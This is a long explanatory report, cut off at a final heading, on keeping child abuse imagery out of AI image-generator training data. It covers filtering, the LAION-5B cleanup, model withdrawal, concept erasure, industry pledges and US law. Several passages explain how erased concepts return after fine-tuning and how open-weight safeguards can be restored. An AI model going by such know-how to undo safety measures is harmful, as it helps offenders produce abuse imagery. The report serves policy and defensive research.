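Adding glasses to an ordinary portrait is a small change. Abuse imagery is more complex and may show a body without a face, so a model that easily draws a child in glasses might need far more than 12 attempts to produce CSAM. But the test models were also weaker than commercial ones, which have more training data and are usually better at combining concepts, so a commercial model might need fewer attempts. Creţu and colleagues had no lawful way to find out which difference matters more.

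The substitute is also an imperfect test of whether a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Children often wear glasses, so some of the pictures the filter missed probably showed the combination, and the models could have learned it directly. In contrast, a model trained on data from which every abuse image had been removed would have no direct examples of CSAM to learn from.

The study's main result is the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models. It is good evidence that a filter that misses 6% of the children in the training images does not stop a model from drawing children, but much weaker evidence of how many attempts someone would need to produce CSAM with a commercial model.

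Better substitutes might help, but every substitute leaves out something about real abuse images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) instead assesses, without generating any images, whether a model has become specialised in harmful content. This could avoid the legal problem of producing CSAM during a test.

### Filtering as one layer among several

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a company that offers a closed-weight model can also check users' requests and the resulting pictures. In a hypothetical example, suppose filtering reduces the chance of an unwanted picture from 80% to 22% per request, and a separate check blocks 99% of unwanted pictures. Filtering would then reduce the share of requests that deliver an unwanted picture to the user from 0.8% to 0.22%. If the two safeguards fail independently, a user would need about 1,360 requests instead of about 370 for a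 95% chance of receiving at least one.

Filtering would add about a thousand requests, each of which gives the company another chance to recognise what the user is trying to do. This helps only if the company checks requests and acts on what it finds. The picture check would not provide more evidence against the user, because it would block about 300 images with or without filtering. Creţu and colleagues warn that small obstacles may not deter motivated offenders, and they call for research on how filtering works combined with other defences.

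Filtering also protects children's privacy. A model cannot memorise a photograph that was not in its training data, so removing 94% of the pictures of children would protect most of the children in them from having their photographs reproduced, even if the model could still learn to draw children from the remaining 6%. Caetano and colleagues recommend removing all pictures of children, whatever they show, for reasons of privacy and consent.

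Better detectors could strengthen the case for filtering. A detector may not have to find every child, because a model might be unable to draw children if few enough pictures of them remain. The OpenAI model that could not draw people offers some support for this. Creţu and colleagues also suggest identifying which pictures contribute most to the unwanted ability. If distant figures in a crowd matter little, developers could focus on removing clearer pictures and keep more of the harmless ones.

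The case for filtering is weaker for an open-weight model. Removing images of children from the training data protects their privacy and may prevent casual misuse, but other people can restore what the developer removed. Hobbyists can also add sexual content back through fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues did not test a model trained on data with both children and sexual content removed. Fine-tuning would have to add more to such a model, but their tests of a perfect filter give little reason to expect that removing both would protect an open-weight model for long.

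Developers could also try to remove the concept of a child from a finished model. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested several ways of doing this on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The methods worked significantly less well for concepts such as "child" than for ordinary objects, and even less well when requests were more detailed.

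Outsiders have little evidence of how well filtering works in commercial models. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well they work. Creţu wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic misuse and publish the results, including any side effects.

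## Can a dataset or a model be cleaned after release?

A developer that finds abuse images before training can delete them. Once it has published a dataset or a model, other people hold copies that it cannot change or delete. LAION faced this problem in December 2023, when the Stanford audit found links to CSAM in LAION-5B. The developers of image generators trained on that dataset still face it.

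### Copies and change logs

LAION took down every accessible copy of the dataset it knew of, along with datasets derived from it. It asked everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspected links, but it could not check whether they did. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that open datasets are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the data. Thorn later found what appeared to be a user-uploaded copy on Hugging Face, where LAION had already removed its own version. Hugging Face disabled access to that copy after Thorn reported it.

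Stanford's researchers also sent the web addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could ask websites to remove the pictures. Removing a picture breaks its link in every copy of the list, but doesn't delete copies of the picture that people have already downloaded for training. Removal can also be slow. LAION called it "a worrying signal" that about a thousand links to already known material still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

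If LAION had deleted only the few thousand links to abuse images, it would have identified those links to anyone looking for them. Public datasets usually sit in a system that records every change so that researchers know which version they are using, and the record of this deletion would have been a list of the links. Hiding the record would not have helped, because anyone with the old version could compare it with the new one.

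Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the audit hoping to find the images and remove them from the dataset, and that this problem made him less optimistic. He concluded that a reissued dataset would have to leave out far more, such as all explicit material or all pictures of children. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps some copies kept for research.

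### How LAION rebuilt its dataset

LAION published its cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It already had fingerprints of its own images, so it could compare them with the 16.2 million fingerprints from C3P and the IWF, and with those from Thiel, without opening any links. LAION had computed its own fingerprints after an unrelated study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on how an attacker could insert false samples into a dataset.

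LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched, but its counts for the separate lists add up to 625 more. LAION does not explain the difference, but a link on both C3P's list and Thiel's would be counted twice and removed only once. Some overlap is likely because C3P had verified many of the images that Thiel found. If no link matched all three lists, 625 links matched two.

The cleaning depended heavily on the audit. C3P's and the IWF's lists can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, or 49%, matched only Thiel's fingerprints. One likely reason is that Thiel had used perceptual matching, which also finds altered copies of listed images. Some of these links may lead to suspected images that nobody verified. LAION advises other dataset makers to obtain fingerprint lists from expert organisations. If LAION had done this without Thiel's help and used only exact fingerprints,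 it would have left about half of the links in place.

To conceal the 2,236 links, LAION removed millions of other entries with them. It published two versions:

| Version | Entries removed | Share of LAION-5B | What LAION removed besides the matched links |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Research | 65 million | 1.1% | Entries that both an image classifier and a text filter marked as suspicious |
| Research-safe | 176 million | 3.0% | The same entries and most other sexual content |

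Comparing the first version with the original gives a list of about 65 million removed links. Suspected CSAM makes up about one in 29,000 of them, and many of those links are probably dead. Anyone with an old copy, or a dataset derived from one, can therefore delete everything on the list without learning which entries were illegal. LAION chose the other entries because they were suspicious, so it may also have removed some abuse images that were on no fingerprint list.

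LAION says Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion in the original. Neither share in the table is large enough to explain the difference, and LAION does not comment on it.

Re-LAION-5B only partly meets Thiel's demand. Both versions keep ordinary pictures of children. The research-safe version leaves out most explicit material, but the research version keeps a good deal of adult sexual content, so a developer could still use it to train a model that learns both concepts and combines them. LAION requires users to state their affiliation before downloading either version and strongly advises against using them for commercial products.

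### Should auditors warn a dataset's makers first?

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. LAION, which heard about the Stanford findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, thinks dataset auditors should do the same. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand, but said the study was not meant as "some kind of gotcha".

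LAION-5B remained available throughout the autumn of 2023, while Thiel audited it. Anyone who downloaded its pictures in those months risked copying illegal images. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day it learned of the report, so it would probably have acted quickly on an earlier warning.

The auditors had reasons to doubt this at the time. Thiel told Hendrix that the person whose tip started the project had already tried and failed to get the suspicious content dealt with. An earlier report to Hugging Face had waited seven months for an answer. Thiel's first sample had also produced no matches, so in September he had nothing solid to tell LAION. A private warning is also less useful for a dataset than for software, because a software company can send its customers a repair, while LAION could only withdraw its own copies and ask other people to do the same. Stanford did inform NCMEC and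 C3P, the organisations that could get the pictures taken off the web.

These are good reasons for waiting until C3P had verified the matches, but they do not explain why journalists received the study before LAION did. A few days' notice would have been little trouble for the auditors and might have let LAION contact the groups it knew were using the dataset.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection acted differently with NudeNet. When it published its audit in 2025, the images it had identified were already gone from the website that distributed the dataset. Its case was simpler because it had only one distributor to notify and the files were images. But the episode shows that auditors can get material removed and still publish their findings.

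### Withdrawing a model

Thiel told Hendrix that limiting access to the datasets made some sense, but that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". He was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. The Stanford report also recommended that models built on it without added safeguards "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*). Thiel did not expect the model to disappear, but he said, "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download" (Fortune, 2023).

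The AI company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, with computing power from Stability AI. It removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after Stanford's recommendation and one day before LAION published its cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

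David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available days before its removal. He and his co-author David Willner believed that their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down (IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024)). The timing supports their belief, but Runway has not confirmed it.

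The model had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal. This suggests that a very large number of copies exist, although one person or automated system can download it repeatedly. In November 2024 Thorn knew of no similar removal by any other platform. One platform told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse. Stanford's researchers had by then published findings on both the training data and the misuse.

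People have also made new models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Thiel estimated in 2023 that there were probably thousands. A fine-tuned model normally contains everything it needs to run, so it keeps working if the original disappears. It may also retain whatever the original learned from abuse images.

In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024), a computer vision researcher urges everyone who works with generative AI to search their servers for affected datasets and models derived from them. A university or company with good records could do this, but a hobbyist who combined several downloaded models two years ago may not know where they came from.

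Withdrawal is still worthwhile, because it stops companies from unknowingly building new products on the model and makes it harder for casual users to find. But it also hinders research, and Thiel himself wanted some people to keep access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 to study how the abuse images had affected it. Thorn recommends that platforms remove any model trained with CSAM, and its derivatives, and offer them again only after their developers have rebuilt them without that material.

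### Retraining and unlearning

To retrain a model from scratch, the developer discards its weights, removes the abuse images from the dataset and trains again. This is the surest way to remove the images' influence, but it is expensive, and the developer can still reintroduce that influence by accident. The new model might use a ready-made component trained on the old data, or learn from pictures that the old model generated. Gupta warns that such "second generation" models could learn to produce realistic abuse imagery without training on an original photograph.

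Outsiders would also need assurance that a company had left the images out. Gupta suggests cryptographic proofs of training, which could let an auditor verify that a model was not trained on known abuse images even if the company keeps the model private. He calls this research a promising start.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of some training examples from a model without the expense of retraining it. If a developer trained the model on a dataset *D* and wants to remove examples *F*, the developer tries to alter the model so that it behaves as if it had been trained on *D* without *F*. The most direct way to check the result is to train a second model on *D* without *F* and compare the two, but this requires the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid.

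Researchers test unlearning indirectly, by checking whether the altered model still reveals the removed information and whether it can still do everything else. The review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) explains that without reliable tests, it is difficult to know whether a model has forgotten something or whether someone could still extract it. For abuse images, the most obvious test is illegal in most places, because a model that failed it would produce CSAM. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Stanford and many other institutions expressed their doubts about unlearning in the title of a paper written partly for policymakers, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

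### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure, unlike unlearning, aims to stop a model from drawing a subject, regardless of which training examples taught it that subject. The distinction matters for CSAM because a model that had perfectly unlearned every abuse image might still produce abuse imagery by combining lawful concepts. Erasing the concept might prevent this while leaving the influence of real victims' images in the weights. A survivor who wants her pictures out of the model therefore needs unlearning or retraining. Erasure is closer to what a hotline needs if it wants fewer new images.

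One early method, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept and no collection of pictures. Take lighthouses as a harmless example. At each step, an image model estimates the noise in an unfinished picture. Let *u* be its estimate without a caption and *c* its estimate with the caption "lighthouse". The difference, *c* − *u*, is what the word contributes. The developer then trains a copy of the model to respond to the word with

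*u* − *k*(*c* − *u*),

where *k* is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. The copy now moves away from lighthouses when somebody asks for one. In the original tests, this removed sexually explicit content about as well as training a model on censored data.

Other methods weaken the connections between a word and the parts of the picture it influences, or directly calculate the necessary changes to the model's weights. All of them cost far less than retraining, which is why developers use them. But the Princeton thesis on unlearning found that such methods work less well for "child" than for ordinary objects.

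Techniques for erasing a concept from a model can also damage what the developer wanted to keep. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested how erasing one concept affects others and concluded that existing techniques do not preserve the model's quality well enough. Erasing the concept of a child from a finished model could plausibly distort pictures of mothers and playgrounds, as filtering the training data did.

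### Does the removal last?

Erasing a concept from a model is useful against abuse only if the concept stays erased, and recent evaluations suggest it often doesn't. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two prominent erasure methods on everyday objects and found that a little further training could restore the model's ability to produce high-quality images of them. The methods had mostly changed how the model responded to requests and left much of its underlying ability to draw the objects intact.

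An erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers erased cars from an early version of Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model. When they asked it for a photograph of an aeroplane, cars reappeared. A hobbyist who adapted such a model for an innocent purpose could undo its safeguards without noticing.

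*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Image models contain many small units called attention heads, which help determine how parts of the picture and the caption affect each other. The researchers fine-tuned models with several common methods and found that some heads barely changed with any of them. When they fine-tuned models from which a concept had been erased, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads did. An erasure method's changes to the stable heads may therefore be among the first to disappear.

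Their own method leaves the stable heads alone and changes other parts of the model. In their experiments, which included erasing the concept of a gun, this made the erasure more resistant to later fine-tuning. They designed the method for fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, so the results are better evidence about accidentally undoing an erasure than about deliberate attempts to restore the concept.

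Later removals can also interfere with earlier ones. In *CATA* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn several categories one after another. The model's accuracy on each category dropped sharply when it unlearned that category, but had partly recovered by the end of the series. A developer that receives removal requests from families over several years could therefore partly undo earlier removals by honouring new ones. It could test for this by rechecking every earlier removal after each new one, but the checks would take more work as requests accumulated.

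The evidence for chatbots is no stronger. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that tests have not yet established that information removed from a model stays removed after later updates. It also points out that a chatbot can draw on information outside its weights, such as stored memories and retrieved documents. A chatbot could therefore repeat a child's name from a saved conversation even after the company had removed the name from its model.

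These results make erasure a reasonable extra safeguard for a closed-weight model, because its developer controls all further training and can repeat the erasure if the concept returns. For an open-weight model, erasure may only delay someone who wants to restore the concept.

### Orders to destroy a model

Garcia's lawsuit asked for algorithmic disgorgement, the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data. By December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had used this remedy in five cases, according to 404 Media. Two of them concerned children: a settlement with Amazon over recordings of children's voices made by its Alexa assistant, and a case involving a children's weight-loss app that had allegedly failed to obtain proper parental consent.

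Both cases were about privacy, and no regulator appears to have ordered a company to destroy an image generator because its training data contained CSAM. After withdrawing LAION-5B, LAION discussed the matter with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and said that European privacy law required the CSAM data to be deleted immediately. LAION did not mention in its statement the models that others had trained on the dataset.

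A deletion order works best when the company has the only copy. Amazon can delete a model that runs on its own servers. Runway could delete its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but no order against Runway would remove the model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

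## What does careful data curation involve, and who has committed to it?

Developers cannot recall the copies of a dataset or model that other people have downloaded, so they have to do most of the curation before release. The main guidance is the "Safety by Design" guidelines that Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human published in April 2024 with seven companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. Safety by design means planning against misuse while building a product, instead of adding protections after someone has been harmed. The guidelines cover developing a model, releasing it and maintaining it afterwards.

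NIST, the US standards institute, also discusses CSAM in AI 100-4, its guidance on AI-generated content. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*, a law firm's summary, lists training data filtering first among the practices. UNICEF updated its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. According to UNRIC's *UNICEF*, a United Nations summary, the new edition treats datasets contaminated with illegal content as a problem in the AI supply chain, alongside child labour.

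OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), contains detailed advice on laws, reporting and product safeguards but no recommendation on curating training data. Thorn, whose own guidelines start with training data, was among the groups that gave feedback on the blueprint, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*.

### Preparing the data

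Suppose a company is choosing training data for an image generator that illustrates school textbooks. Thorn advises developers to know where their data comes from and to leave out any source that experts have linked to CSAM. The company can block such websites before it downloads anything, using lists that the Internet Watch Foundation and Interpol maintain. It could also license pictures from publishers, which would be safer than crawling the web but provide far fewer images.

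For every image it keeps, a company should record the web address, the download date and any existing dataset the image came from. Web addresses are needed to get abuse images taken down, and Amazon's reports to NCMEC at first lacked them. OpenAI recommends that companies' reports to NCMEC include the file, its fingerprint, when the company detected it and whether it appears to be AI-generated. The company can describe the whole collection in a datasheet, which explains how the dataset's makers gathered it, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

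Next, the company scans the images. Thorn's guidelines call for hash matching, classifiers or similar tools before training, unless the company can establish that somebody has already audited the dataset for CSAM. They also call for the same checks, where possible, on data the company already holds. If the company finds abuse images in someone else's published dataset, it should tell that dataset's curators. A general filter for adult content is not enough. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, warns that such filters may miss signs specific to abuse images, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where they were made.

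The company then removes flagged files from the training collection. Thorn recommends that companies write procedures for reporting and preserving abuse images where the law requires or permits this, and train staff to follow them. In practice, the company needs a restricted place to store the files. OpenAI's blueprint recommends having a person review files before they are reported, and grouping related files into one report. A company that finds 40 suspected images from one website could therefore send NCMEC a single report.

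Even after removing CSAM, the company has to consider lawful images that are risky in combination. Thorn advises developers of open models to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It advises developers of tools that make people look younger, which film studios use to show an actor at an earlier age, to exclude adult sexual content entirely. This is easy for the textbook company, which needs images of playgrounds and classrooms but no pornography, while a developer of a general image generator has to give up more. Thorn rated the expected benefit of separating the two kinds of content as "significant" in 2024, before Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out children offered only limited protection.

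### Documenting, testing and maintaining the model

Thorn recommends that companies include a section on child safety in the model card they publish when a model is ready. To make this section useful, the company would need to report when it scanned its data, which tools it used, how much data it checked and how many abuse images it found, rather than merely state that it filters for CSAM. Universities can ask for similar evidence before research begins. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants ethics boards to require reasonable steps to ensure that a project's dataset contains no abuse images and does not violate children's privacy.

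Thorn also recommends red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. It says developers should do this throughout development and after any update that increases the risk. However, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, even if it is simulated.

One lawful option in Thorn's guidelines is to test separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. If it does both well and is good at combining other concepts, it may also be able to produce abuse imagery. The textbook model has to draw children, so its makers would want it to be unable to produce sexual content. The test is indirect, and Thorn acknowledges that researchers are still working out when models can combine concepts. A 2025 Thorn presentation also noted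 a lack of standard test sets and of methods that work at scale.

After release, outsiders may notice what the company missed. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends that distributors of datasets and models give users a way to report abusive content. Reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. Hugging Face, for example, took seven months to give an answer about LAION-5B.

Finally, the company should scan its data again as fingerprint lists grow. This follows from Thorn's advice to check data already held, and some companies do something similar for models. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, rechecks the models its customers have uploaded whenever Thorn adds to a list of models made for producing abuse imagery. Civitai, which hosts other people's models, checks its whole collection daily against its own list. If the textbook company stores fingerprints of its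 training images, it can repeat the comparison without downloading the images again. If it finds a match after the model has learned from the image, it would also have to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Who has signed

Thorn (2024) announced the first commitments on 23 April 2024. Eleven companies have now signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to detect and remove CSAM from training data, report confirmed cases and publish their progress. They also promised to address the risk of having depictions of children and adult sexual content in the same image, video or audio dataset, but they can choose how. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

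Several developers of open-weight models are on the list, including Meta, Mistral AI and Stability AI. The list has no Chinese developers, although companies such as DeepSeek also release open-weight models. Black Forest Labs, which supplied Mistral AI's image generation, is also missing.

Common Crawl, LAION and Hugging Face are among the organisations most important to the supply of training data. Thorn's guidelines class them as data hosts and recommend that hosts scan for CSAM and separate risky combinations of content. None of the three has signed, although Hugging Face helped to write the guidelines. A developer that keeps its own promise may therefore still start from a dataset whose distributor has made no such promise.

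### What the signatories report

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual progress report on all the signatories, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Eight companies answered questions about their work. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their own reports. Civitai and Invoke said they had no training data to clean because they do not build their own models. The table covers seven companies that train models, and its Amazon entry uses the company's later report on 2025.

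| Company | What it reports about training data | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Scanned billions of public items and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM | How many abuse images the scan missed |
| Anthropic | Was setting up hash matching and had begun filtering adult content from crawled images | How much earlier data went unscanned |
| Google | Uses hash matching and classifiers; found "a number of instances" of CSAM in 2025 | How many it found, and in how much data |
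| Meta | Filters all data except sources that people have fully reviewed or that have standard protections | Which sources it exempted |
| Metaphysic | Uses film studios' data, reviews every item and found no CSAM | Whether its reviewers missed anything |
| Mistral AI | Blocks risky websites and removes all nudity from images | How well its classifiers work |
| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and other harmful content | Which methods it uses, and what they miss |

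Some of the checks described in these answers are weaker than they seem. Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other child sexual exploitation material. According to a footnote, the figure refers to its filter for sexual content in general. It measures how much data passed through that filter, not how much abuse material the filter caught. Portnoff and Simpson point out that such a filter may miss abuse images with unusual features and pictures that sexualise a child without nudity.

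Meta's exemption could also let abuse images through. Meta decides whether a platform has standard protections partly by considering whether its terms prohibit CSAM and whether it publicly says that it screens for such material. But a platform that scans uploads can still hold older abuse images, which is how Thiel explained the links to mainstream social media sites that he found in LAION-5B. Meta's approach saves it from scanning the same material twice, but scanning these sources anyway would be safer.

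Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for films, described the strictest process. It requires studios to guarantee that their footage contains nothing illegal and that the people shown have agreed to its use. It also uses software to separate sexual content from pictures of children, and says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate. That figure is a poor measure of how much the detector misses, because if only 2% of images were sexual, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Metaphysic's age-estimation tools perform worse. Most developers could not copy the whole process because they train on far more data than people can review.

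Anthropic's answer suggests that at least one company signed before doing the work. A year after committing, Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data. It made no image-generating models in that period, which reduced the immediate risk. By January 2026, it had told Bloomberg that it scanned its training data and had reported no CSAM from it.

The companies also differ in what they tell people who use their models. Metaphysic said that all its datasets and models had a card with child safety information, and Anthropic said it had added a child safety section to its model cards. Google said it publishes model cards for its most capable models and its open models but did not mention such a section. Mistral AI had not added one and was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act. When answering about this commitment, OpenAI described collaboration with its product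 team but did not mention model cards. Labs can also explain their data choices in system cards, longer documents that accompany some releases, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3.

### Do the companies keep their promises?

The clearest evidence comes from three small companies that agreed to report every three months. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended this schedule to all the companies, but the others agreed only to annual reports, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. Thorn (2025) summarises the quarterly results. In July 2024 Civitai was not yet testing models before hosting them and did not include child safety information in model descriptions. Neither had changed by the annual report, which covers the period to April 2025. Metaphysic had not introduced regular red teaming by July 2024. In October it reported no new progress, citing other priorities while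 it raised money, and by the time of the annual report it had held only two trial exercises.

Civitai did make progress elsewhere, introducing software to check generated images and removing 282 models that it found could produce abuse imagery or other exploitative material. It said that limited hardware and a lack of automated tools made it hard to assess all the models it already hosted, which is plausible given how few lawful tests exist.

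These companies may look worse than the larger ones partly because they disclosed more. Thorn listed unfinished work only for companies that agreed to an analysis of their answers. Among the companies that train their own models, only Metaphysic received this analysis for training data. Google, Meta and OpenAI may therefore have had gaps that this part of the report does not list.

Thorn says in the report that it did not verify any of the answers, and one of Civitai's figures is inconsistent. In October 2024, Civitai reported preventing more than 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce abuse imagery, but the later annual report gives 380 for the whole period since Civitai joined. A running total should not fall, so Civitai may have changed its definition, corrected an error or counted an earlier period the first time, but readers cannot tell which of these happened.

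Thorn's commercial ties also make it an imperfect judge. It sells detection tools of the kind its guidelines recommend, and Amazon supports it with cloud computing credits. Its reports could still be accurate, and Thorn criticises several signatories in them, but an auditor without such ties would be more convincing.

### Is a voluntary pledge better than nothing?

Supporters can point to the pledge's quick spread. Ten companies had signed by the end of April 2024, and within about a year most had publicly described their training data checks. Runway is not on the list of signatories but says its approach closely follows Thorn's principles. The Thorn review reports that a working group at IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, voted in September 2025 to send to ballot a draft based on the same approach. A formal standard could give outside auditors specific requirements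 to check.

The first year's results are too weak to prove that Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously, although the same review presents them as proof. They are mostly counts of activity, such as blocked requests, removed models and filtered datasets, and some companies may have done the same work without signing. The review also counts hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC as a success without saying how many proved correct, and Amazon later retracted more than a million of its own reports. To establish an effect, companies would need to measure how much abuse material their models produced or their datasets contained before and after each change. Thorn itself has called for this kind of measurement.

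Thorn expects some companies never to sign a pledge, others to sign without following through, and others to act too slowly. Its case study of Stable Diffusion lists three obstacles that companies describe: they do not know which models are unsafe, they lack tools to detect CSAM at scale, and they have little financial reason to pay for the work. A pledge can help by spreading knowledge and tools. It does much less to change the financial incentive, because a company that ignores its promise risks bad publicity but no legal penalty.

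Critics make a similar point about voluntary AI commitments in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades companies on safety, found that without common rules a few companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. In OpenAI's blueprint, two US state attorneys general write that voluntary frameworks are only as strong as the detail of their promises and companies' willingness to answer for them. By that standard the training data pledge is weak, because it sets no minimum recall, no deadline for scanning old data and no requirement to publish what a scan found.

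Amazon's experience supports the critics. It had signed the pledge, which may have encouraged it to scan its data, but it gave the number of confirmed abuse images only after a US senator wrote to ask. That number let the public judge the scan. Amazon then included it in its annual report and said it had improved its detection.

Hobbyists who adapt open-weight models are harder to reach by either route. They rarely sign industry pledges, and Thorn notes that many lack access to matching tools and that some doubt that AI-generated CSAM does harm or that safeguards work. Thorn proposes that larger institutions clean datasets with fingerprint lists and classifiers, have independent organisations audit them, and then release them for anyone to use. This would help careful hobbyists, who cannot clean datasets alone, but it would not stop people who want to train on abuse images.

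## What does the law allow and require when training data is searched?

Voluntary pledges for developers include searching their data for CSAM and testing what their models can produce, but either check can break the law. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, so a developer that downloads a suspicious picture to inspect it may commit an offence. Testers may also commit one, because confirming that a model can produce abuse imagery usually means generating some. Germany, for example, punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

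### Possession and reporting in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 20 if the images show a child under 12. Someone who downloads millions of pictures for a dataset without suspecting that any of them show abuse has probably not committed this offence, but they can no longer claim ignorance once a scan flags a picture.

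The law gives a defence to a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This protects someone who receives an unwanted picture, but not a researcher who finds a thousand in a dataset. David Thiel told Hendrix that possession laws usually concern something more intentional than having a thousand abuse images among almost 6 billion, and that nobody was sure how the laws applied to people who held copies of LAION-5B's pictures. He also did not know whether he could lawfully publish the list of links.

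A separate law, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Providers that report must keep the material for a year, and section 2258B protects them from most lawsuits and criminal charges over the reporting and storage.

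One common reason for keeping searches voluntary is that courts might treat a company forced to search its users' accounts as an agent of the government. They could then exclude the evidence because it was found without a warrant. This reason is weaker for training data, since the pictures come mostly from public websites rather than private accounts.

The reporting duty applies only to companies that run communication, storage or computing services for other people. Most large AI companies do, but a university laboratory or a nonprofit that only publishes a dataset may not. Such a group might have no duty to report what it finds, and no protection under section 2258B if it keeps the files as evidence.

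Stricter reporting rules would not necessarily help. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) examines a bill that would have companies tell NCMEC when an image involves AI. It warns that companies might report an AI element even if someone had made only minor edits. Companies already have an incentive to report first and leave NCMEC and the police to work out the details, as Amazon's million retracted reports illustrate.

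### The legal risk of testing a model

Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse images in the United States but not others, such as faked pornographic images of teenage girls. Testers cannot know in advance which kind a model will produce, so this protection offers them little reassurance.

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including technology company staff, police officers and victims. They found that legal risk was holding back mainstream AI companies' efforts to test their models for CSAM, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Pfefferkorn says the testers have "one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face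 no such restraint.

The uncertainty also affects specialists. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Mithani that his organisation would do more testing and research on specific models if it knew which parts of that work were legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to look at the images.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. She considers a law the most effective option because the alternatives are easier to reverse or harder to extend to everyone:

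| Option | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Private agreements between companies and the Department of Justice | Each company has to negotiate its own |
| A public letter in which the department promises not to prosecute | The department can withdraw it |
| An executive order | The next president can revoke it |
| State laws, such as an exception for testers in Arkansas | They do not protect anyone from federal prosecution |

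The public letter has a precedent. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Before that, researchers who found a flaw had reason to keep quiet about it. Prosecutors would have to accept more in the case of CSAM, because a security researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw without creating anything illegal. In a January 2026 *New York Times* article after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

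### The developer who lost his Google account

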